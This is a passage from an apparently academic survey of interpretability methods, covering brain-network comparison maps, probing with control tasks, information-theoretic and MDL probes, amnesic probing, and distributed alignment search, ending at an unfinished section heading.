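Others think linear maps are already too flexible. The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* (2024) argues that when researchers rank artificial networks by how well a linear regression on their activations predicts brain recordings, they are mostly rediscovering the biases of linear regression. If so, a high score doesn't mean the network works like a brain. One stricter alternative is soft matching, which pairs individual units of the network with individual neurons.

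Geiger and colleagues cite *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) for the suggestion that linear maps may be too permissive. Thobani and colleagues discuss this worry, but their measurements mostly suggest the opposite. Assuming that two mice process images in the same way, they propose finding the strictest class of maps that still predicts one mouse's responses from the other's as accurately as possible, then using the same class to compare a brain with an artificial network.

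A good class should match the same area across animals without also matching different areas. To measure this, Thobani and colleagues use a silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. To take some made-up numbers, a good class might give $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for a score of 0.75. A class that is too strict fails to match even the same area. If it gives $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$, the score falls to 0.22. A class that is too flexible matches everything, and with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$ the score is 0.5.

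They first tried this on artificial vision networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear maps between the same layer of two networks were only moderately accurate in the intermediate layers. The cause was the non-linear activation function at the end of each layer. Before that step, the two networks' activations were close to linearly related. So Thobani and colleagues built a map that inverts the activation function $\sigma$, applies a linear map and then reapplies $\sigma$:

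$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(W\sigma^{-1}(x) + c\big).$$

Here $x$ is one network's activations, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of the other network's activations, and the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ are fitted to data. This map was more accurate than a linear one and better at telling layers apart. A seven-layer neural network trained as a map was hardly more accurate, and it blurred the differences between layers. Soft matching was less accurate than linear maps and worse at telling layers apart.

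The ranking was similar in recordings from 31 mice, where an approximate version of the map above predicted responses best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching. In human fMRI data, ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, did best. Sparse regression, which is stricter and pushes many weights to zero, was less accurate and could no longer separate brain areas. Modeling the activation function did not clearly help in humans, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show its effect.

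Thobani and colleagues also made the comparison more demanding without narrowing the class of maps, by predicting in both directions. Linear maps from artificial networks to human brain data hardly distinguished between the networks, but linear maps in the other direction separated them clearly, because they can expose features of a network that the brain lacks.

These results depend on having several systems that we already believe work in the same way. Researchers can get such artificial networks by retraining from different random seeds, though Thobani and colleagues are unsure whether these networks differ in the way that brains do. They also compared only a handful of classes of map, so a stricter class might do equally well. They suspect the best class lies between soft matching and their non-linear map, because earlier work found that individual neurons in different brains have similar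 tuning, which an unrestricted linear map ignores.

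## How powerful probes learn the task themselves

A probe is a decoder for an artificial neural network. Researchers freeze the network, collect its hidden states on many inputs, and train a separate model to predict some property of the input from those states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe for layer $k$ is linear,

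$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $h_k$ is the hidden state, training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities.

In the image classifier ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of images. The error rate was 94% for a probe after the first block of layers and 31% for one after the last block. No layer can add information about an image, so the improvement must come from later layers putting the information in a format the probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the photograph's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph.

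A probe's high accuracy is ambiguous because the probe itself is trained. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. The hidden states may encode parts of speech, or they may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that "dog" is a noun. Alain and Bengio warned that a large enough model can fit random labels, and that a probe's measurements would then be meaningless.

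### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to measure how much probes learn the task themselves. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label, and it has to guess for words that are missing from its training data.

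Selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of their own.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
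| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLPs were a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and more than 20 points more accurate on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real task, so most of that capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random labels, reaching 71.2% accuracy on them.

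The results for syntax were harder to interpret. The probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, and the control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. But its three-point lead on the real task might come from syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract, so we can't tell from selectivity alone which probe gives the better picture of ELMo.

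Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess parts of speech even if that layer represents them no better. Probes on an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers, placed on top of its trained word vectors, reached 96.3% accuracy but a selectivity of only 20.6.

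Researchers still use control tasks, and some networks give very clear results. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes that tracked parity (whether a count is odd or even) with almost 100% accuracy, while control probes stayed at 50%. However, a control only covers the shortcut its labels are designed to expose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) needed a different control. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position exposes this shortcut, which random labels for word types would miss.

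Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two syntactic properties that depend mostly on context, because the control labels, which are fixed by the word alone, were easier to decode than the real ones. Yet selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the language model trained. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy on control labels and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. So the probe may not be responsible for all of the control accuracy.

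High selectivity shows that a probe for a property can't do as well by memorizing arbitrary labels, but the probe may still have computed the property from other information in the model's state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Why the best probe measures the sentence

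Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining probes. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a hidden state $R$ contains about a property $T$, they argued, the natural quantity is mutual information:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For parts of speech in English, $H(T)$ is about 3.6 bits.

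Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper bound. Its average loss in bits, the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, equals the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's own error, which is never negative. Therefore

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe has a smaller error and so gives a tighter bound on mutual information. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the state encodes the property or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the state.

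The same framework leads to an awkward conclusion. Let $S$ be a sentence and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the sequence of hidden states that the language model BERT computes for it. If no two sentences produce the same states, there is an inverse function that recovers the sentence. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function can never add information about $T$, so

$$I(T; S) \;\ge\; I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T; S).$$

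The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal. BERT's states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech, or anything else, as the sentence itself.

The assumption is mild. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector.

The proof applies to every layer of BERT, and even to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences produce different states. It therefore doesn't depend on what BERT learned. A perfect probe would get the same score on every layer and on the random network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from such a probe, but nothing about the representations. The earlier argument about the retina made the same point without a proof. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the later consensus that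 a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

Real probes can miss information that a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep MLP probes in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish it was 4.2% lower than for fastText. The true value can't be lower, because BERT's states determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had too little data to extract everything. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate was higher for BERT in all eleven languages, but never by more than about 12%. Even though these probes were deliberately unrestricted, their results still depended on the choice of probe and dataset.

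Pimentel and colleagues also criticized control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label. Maximizing selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. They accepted that one representation can make a property easier to extract than another, and that many advocates of simple probes had this in mind, but they didn't supply the definition of "ease of extraction" that this idea needed.

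### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define ease of extraction by the length of a message. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With 45 equally likely tags, each label takes 5.5 bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.99, it takes only 0.014 bits. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

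One way to include this cost is the variational code, whose length is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[C(\theta)\big], \qquad C(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a hidden state, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the probe's weights and $C(\theta)$ the code length of all the labels given those weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a new distribution $\beta$. The first term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, which is the code length of the probe. The second is the code length of the labels once Bob has the probe.

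The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, \ldots, t_S$, the length is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

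If a few examples are enough to learn the labels, most blocks are cheap and the message is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with the unselective two-layer MLP. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Each cell gives the result for real labels, then for control labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
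|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. At layer 1 the accuracies were less than six points apart, while the code for the random labels was five times as long. Training with the variational code also removed unneeded units. At layer 1 it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels. Code length hardly changed with the probe's size or random seed, whereas accuracy sometimes changed enough to alter which layer looked better.

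Measuring code length is a clear improvement on measuring accuracy, but a short code doesn't prove that the network learned the property. In another part-of-speech experiment, Voita and Titov found that the first layer of trained ELMo needed 209 kbits with the variational code, while the word vectors alone needed 483. When they replaced the weights above the word vectors with random ones, the first layer still needed only 273 kbits. Random layers mix in some context, which helps to identify parts of speech.

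The price also depends on who sets it. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that researchers can choose the prior $\alpha$ to favor almost any probe. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity together. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the set of such probes forms a frontier. For linear probes, they trace the frontier by minimizing

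$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*,$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is the label for state $h^{(i)}$, and the nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ (the sum of the weight matrix's singular values) measures complexity. Raising $\lambda$ gives simpler and usually less accurate probes. For MLPs, they measure complexity by how well the same architecture can memorize shuffled labels in its training data. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes a representation in one number.

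Their results show the risk of simply choosing the simplest probe. On parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both fastText and a one-hot code, which only identifies the word, beat BERT at every level of complexity. Few people would conclude that a word's identity encodes more grammar than BERT does. The task was too easy, since looking up each word's usual tag in a dictionary already gives 86% accuracy in English. When the probes had to reconstruct a sentence's whole grammatical tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the one-hot code. BERT also led in the other four languages except Marathi.

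### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information instead of charging for the probe. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors and define the remaining uncertainty as the best loss that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

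The usable information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, and the argument about BERT applies again.

With a smaller family, processing can create usable information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with an enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is useful to someone who can't break the code. Processing also creates usable information in the exclusive-or example. Suppose all four combinations of the neurons $a$ and $b$ are equally likely and $\mathcal{V}$ contains the linear readouts followed by a softmax. The best such readout of $a$ and $b$ gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information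 about the exclusive-or is 0 bits. Adding the third neuron, $ab$, raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit with or without it.

This gives a precise meaning to the neuroscientists' distinction between explicit and implicit information. Restricting $\mathcal{V}$ has a practical benefit as well. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the estimated and true usable information is, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, no larger than

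$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_{N}(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $B$ limits how large the log-probabilities can be, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. For typical families, both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A researcher needs more data to trust the result when the family is more flexible.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between representations. But the theory gives no rule for choosing the family. The definition of $\mathcal{V}$-abstraction, where $\mathcal{V}$ is the class of permitted alignment maps, has the same gap. One later proposal, the architectural bottleneck principle, is to give the probe the same form as the network component that reads the state.

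### Decodable but unused

Penalizing a probe's complexity cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such information by deleting it from the final hidden states and checking whether BERT could still predict words.

They first train a linear probe with weights $W$ to predict the property. They then project every hidden state onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that $W$ ignores. For a probe that reads a single direction $w$ of length 1, the projection is

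$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

This probe can no longer extract any information from the states, but another one might, so they train a new probe on the projected states and project again. They stop when a linear probe can do little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions from the original states.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

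| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Deleting part-of-speech information did far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT's word-prediction layer probably relies on that information. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, yet deleting that information did no harm. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 of 768 directions would ruin almost any representation. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion.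 Six is a small sample, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a property can be decodable but unused.

"Unused" applies only to the layer that Elazar and colleagues tested. The 94% accuracy is also unusually high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When they hid that word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and deleting information about phrase starts from the final layer lowered it by less than a percentage point. Deleting the information from layers 5 and 7 lowered accuracy more, which suggests that BERT uses it in earlier layers and that it is still present in the final one.

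Amnesic probing is also limited because it removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy when the word was visible. The later layers must have rebuilt the property from information that the deletion left behind. If a deletion has no effect, the network could therefore still be using a non-linear version of the property. An effect doesn't prove that the network uses the property either, because the deleted directions may carry other information that correlates with it.

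An interchange intervention is more specific than deletion because it tests for one particular output. It can still have the same problem as a probe, even though the frozen network has to produce the answer, because researchers usually train the alignment map just as they train a probe. They have since adapted control tasks to interventions. Sutter and colleagues write that probing researchers never settled how to balance complexity against accuracy, and that the same choice now arises for alignment maps.

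## Learned linear subspaces and the reasons for keeping maps linear

Early causal abstraction experiments on neural networks did not train an alignment map. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) assigned each variable in an algorithm to a whole vector of neurons and searched for the layer and token position that worked best. They tested BERT on logic problems, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% right, and swapping vectors between inputs showed that it partly followed a tree-shaped logical algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

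If a vector encodes two variables, swapping the whole vector changes both. Swapping only some of its neurons can isolate one variable, but not when each neuron encodes part of both, as in the rotated AND network. Even when the right group of neurons exists, it is hard to find, since a layer of 768 neurons has $2^{768}$ possible groups.

### Distributed alignment search

DAS replaces the search over groups of neurons with a search over rotations. The researcher first decides how many coordinates, $k$, each variable gets. For one variable, a training step goes like this:

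1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates (and possibly reflects) them.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of $Rh_b$ with those of $Rh_s$.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$, which undoes the rotation, and run the later layers on the result.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compute the cross-entropy between its output and the network's output probabilities.
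6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy. The network's own weights never change.

Steps 2 to 4 reduce to one formula. Let $P$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $k$ rows of $R$. The patched state is

$$h = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

$PP^\top$ projects the difference between the two states onto the subspace assigned to the variable, so everything outside that subspace keeps its base value. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form on much larger models.

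In the AND network, $P$ is the single column (0.94, 0.34). Take the base (0, 1), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 0), with hidden state (0.94, 0.34). The difference $h_s - h_b$ is (1.28, −0.60), and

$$P^\top(h_s - h_b) = 0.94 \times 1.28 - 0.34 \times 0.60 = 1.00.$$

The patched state is therefore (−0.34, 0.94) + 1.00 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its entries sum to 1.88, which exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs True. The algorithm also outputs True, because it now has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base. Copying the whole source state would have given a sum of 1.28 and the wrong output, False.

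The correct angle here is 20°, but any angle from about 14° to 23° also gives an IIA of 100%, because IIA depends only on whether the sum is above the threshold. So even in a network with two units, a perfect score does not identify the exact direction.

### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to three-layer networks that had learned hierarchical equality. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer when each variable is assigned eight coordinates. The last column shows the best result in layer 1 from a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

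| Variables the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, no rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E_1$ and $E_2$ | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| $E_1$ only | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| A copy of $x_1$ | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

The tree algorithm fit the first layer perfectly, while the algorithm that copies $x_1$ did no better than chance anywhere. One coordinate per variable gave 88% and two gave 97%, so small subspaces were nearly enough. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data, so they are weak evidence of how well the fit holds on new inputs.

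The 90% for $E_1$ alone is odd, because the subspace that worked for $E_1$ in the first row should work here too. Gradient descent probably missed a better rotation, which means a low IIA can result from a failed search.

A high IIA can also mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In layer 9, DAS found a subspace for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split this subspace into parts that identified the individual words, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had stored the identities of the two words, and later layers could work out how they were related. The same check for the identity of $x_1$ inside the subspace for $E_1$ gave only 51%, so the hierarchical equality network had computed an equality.

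### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

DAS requires a separate run for every subspace size a researcher wants to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Variable $j$ gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. During training, the patch mixes source and base, and the source's share of coordinate $i$ is

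$$M_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right).$$

The share is close to 1 well inside the boundaries and close to 0 well outside them. Because it changes smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the boundaries, and the final test rounds every share to 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount, such as \$3.50, lay between two given prices. It was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

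| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 70% | about 60% |
| The two prices as an interval | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions of the hidden state.

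The best evidence that these subspaces are real is that they worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with prices of \$5.49 and \$8.49, then tested it with \$2.51 and \$5.51. IIA was 94% with the original prices and 95% with the new ones. A rotation learned with "yes" and "no" answers still reached 83% IIA when the answers were "True" and "False".

### Evidence for linear encoding

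DAS can find only linear subspaces. Researchers give several reasons for accepting this limit, but only some of them favor linear maps in particular. Those reasons concern the network, which may encode concepts linearly. Its later layers also process their input through linear operations, and linear edits can steer it or erase information from it. The other reasons concern rotations, which have little capacity and preserve lengths and angles. These properties limit overfitting regardless of how the network encodes information, so they would equally support a non-linear map that was just as constrained.

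The linear representation hypothesis grew partly out of work on word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The hypothesis allows a concept's values to form shapes other than a line. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, arranges the months in a circle within a plane, which is a linear subspace.

Some of the better causal evidence comes from Feucht and colleagues, who asked this model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained DAS separately on months and on ordinary addition, then patched between the two tasks using the subspaces DAS found. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer February, the second month, because 14 is 2 more than 12. These patches worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly on its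 own. In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. They had not trained DAS on any swaps between tasks, so it is hard to dismiss the result as overfitting.

This shows that some important variables have linear encodings, but a method that looks only for linear subspaces can't show whether all of them do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Boundless DAS might miss a variable with a highly non-linear encoding, and other researchers have found encodings that linear maps miss.

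### Why training can produce linear structure

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive conditions under which linear encodings appear. They consider images with two shapes and two colors. Write $s = \pm 1$ for the shape and $c = \pm 1$ for the color. The average hidden state for each combination is

$$\mu(s, c) = \mu_0 + s\,u + c\,v + sc\,w.$$

The vector $w$ is an interaction between shape and color. Changing the shape of a red object moves the state by $2(u + w)$, while changing the shape of a blue one moves it by $2(u - w)$. If $w$ is zero, the two changes are identical and shape has a single direction. Yang and colleagues measure how close a network comes to this ideal by the cosine of the angle between the two changes. When $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular, the cosine is

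$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

They call $\alpha$ "abstraction", a term from neuroscience that has nothing to do with causal abstraction.

For a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, they solve the training process exactly. At the end of training,

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}},$$

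where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the corresponding ratios for the inputs and for the targets the network learns to predict. If the targets simply name the shape and the color, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the encoding becomes perfectly linear, however tangled the inputs are. Predicting the next word is a messier task, so $\nu_y$ may be well above zero in a language model.

Depth helps when the targets are more linear than the inputs. If $\alpha$ is 0 for the inputs and 0.9 for the targets, its final value in the last hidden layer is 0.63 in a network with one hidden layer and 0.85 in a network with six. Small initial weights also help for a while, because $\alpha$ can approach 1 during training and stay there for a long time before settling at its final value.

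Activation functions weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, passing the state through a leaky ReLU (which includes the ordinary ReLU) or the S-shaped error function never moves $\alpha$ further from zero and generally moves it closer. ReLU also makes the final result depend more on the inputs. Under further assumptions, perfectly clean targets guarantee $\alpha = 1$ before a ReLU only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1.

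They checked the first of these results in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the activation function from the block just before the last hidden state. Matching pairs of words in two languages, such as "man" and "hombre", became more parallel for all 18 concepts they tested, but linear probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average. Similarly, activations in Thobani and colleagues' vision networks were closer to linearly related before the activation function than after it.

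The theory makes linear encodings less surprising, but it doesn't justify assuming them everywhere. The exact solutions cover two binary concepts and data with a convenient symmetry, and the results for non-linear networks cover only one hidden layer. The theory also concerns concepts present in the training data, whereas the variables of a hypothesized algorithm may not correspond to anything the network learned.

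### What later layers can read

Another argument is that a network has to read its own hidden states, and it does so linearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, each block of neurons computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)W_{\text{down}},$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The state $h$ enters only through two matrix products, apart from a normalization step beforehand that rescales it. Each neuron therefore responds to weighted sums of the state's entries, much like the downstream neuron in the neuroscientists' argument for linear readouts.

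But the many neurons in a layer can together extract information that no weighted sum contains. The first step of the hand-built network for hierarchical equality extracts $E_1$ this way.

A defender of linear maps can reply that the network hasn't computed $E_1$ until after this step, so a good test should not find $E_1$ in the inputs. This convention is sensible, since otherwise every variable would already be present in the input, but it is a choice about what "computed" means and doesn't follow from the architecture.

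### Steering and erasure

Linear subspaces are also useful in practice. Adding a fixed vector to a language model's hidden states can change its output, and methods for erasing a concept usually remove a linear subspace. The success of such simple edits would be surprising if concepts had no linear encodings.

But steering is weaker evidence than an interchange intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that a successful interchange analysis gives a researcher some control over a network, but control doesn't imply that the analysis would succeed. For example, a steering vector can push the state along a direction whose value is the same on every real input. Swapping that value between two runs would change nothing, so the network can't normally store the concept along that direction.

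The size of the edit matters too. Feucht and colleagues used directions from probes trained on addition to steer Llama's answers about months, which is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. But they had to make the relevant part of the state ten times larger than normal, and they suggest that these directions alone may not fully override what later layers do.

Erasure has a different weakness, which is that linear deletion can be incomplete. Much of the work on erasure starts from the linear representation hypothesis, as Sutter and colleagues note. But BERT's later layers rebuilt part-of-speech information that amnesic probing had removed, so the linear deletion had evidently left enough behind to rebuild it.

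### Lengths and angles

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two, so a patch can never move the base state further than its distance from the source. A general invertible linear map has no such limit. It can read a variable along one direction and write it along another, and if these directions are nearly perpendicular, a small difference between two inputs can become a large change in the state. Orthogonal matrices also make the method fast and numerically stable, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose.

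These are good reasons to prefer rotations when fitting a map, but they don't show that networks store variables at right angles. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, explains the usual assumption by saying that the variables are independent and so their subspaces must be orthogonal. This doesn't follow. Suppose a network stores two numbers $a$ and $b$ as

$$h = a\,(1, 0) + b\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

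The encoding is linear, and the network could change either number without the other. Suppose a base has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, giving the state (0.6, 0.8), and a source has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, giving (1, 0). To leave $b$ alone, a patch must move the state along (1, 0), so a patch that uses a rotation has to swap the first entry. This gives (1, 0.8), in which $a$ is only 0.4, because the first entry also contains some of $b$. No rotation can transfer $a$ correctly, but the linear map with coordinates $h_1 - 0.75h_2$ and $h_2/0.8$ transfers it exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues expect rotations to be sufficient if the linear representation hypothesis is true, but the subspaces must also be orthogonal.

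### How much a rotation can learn

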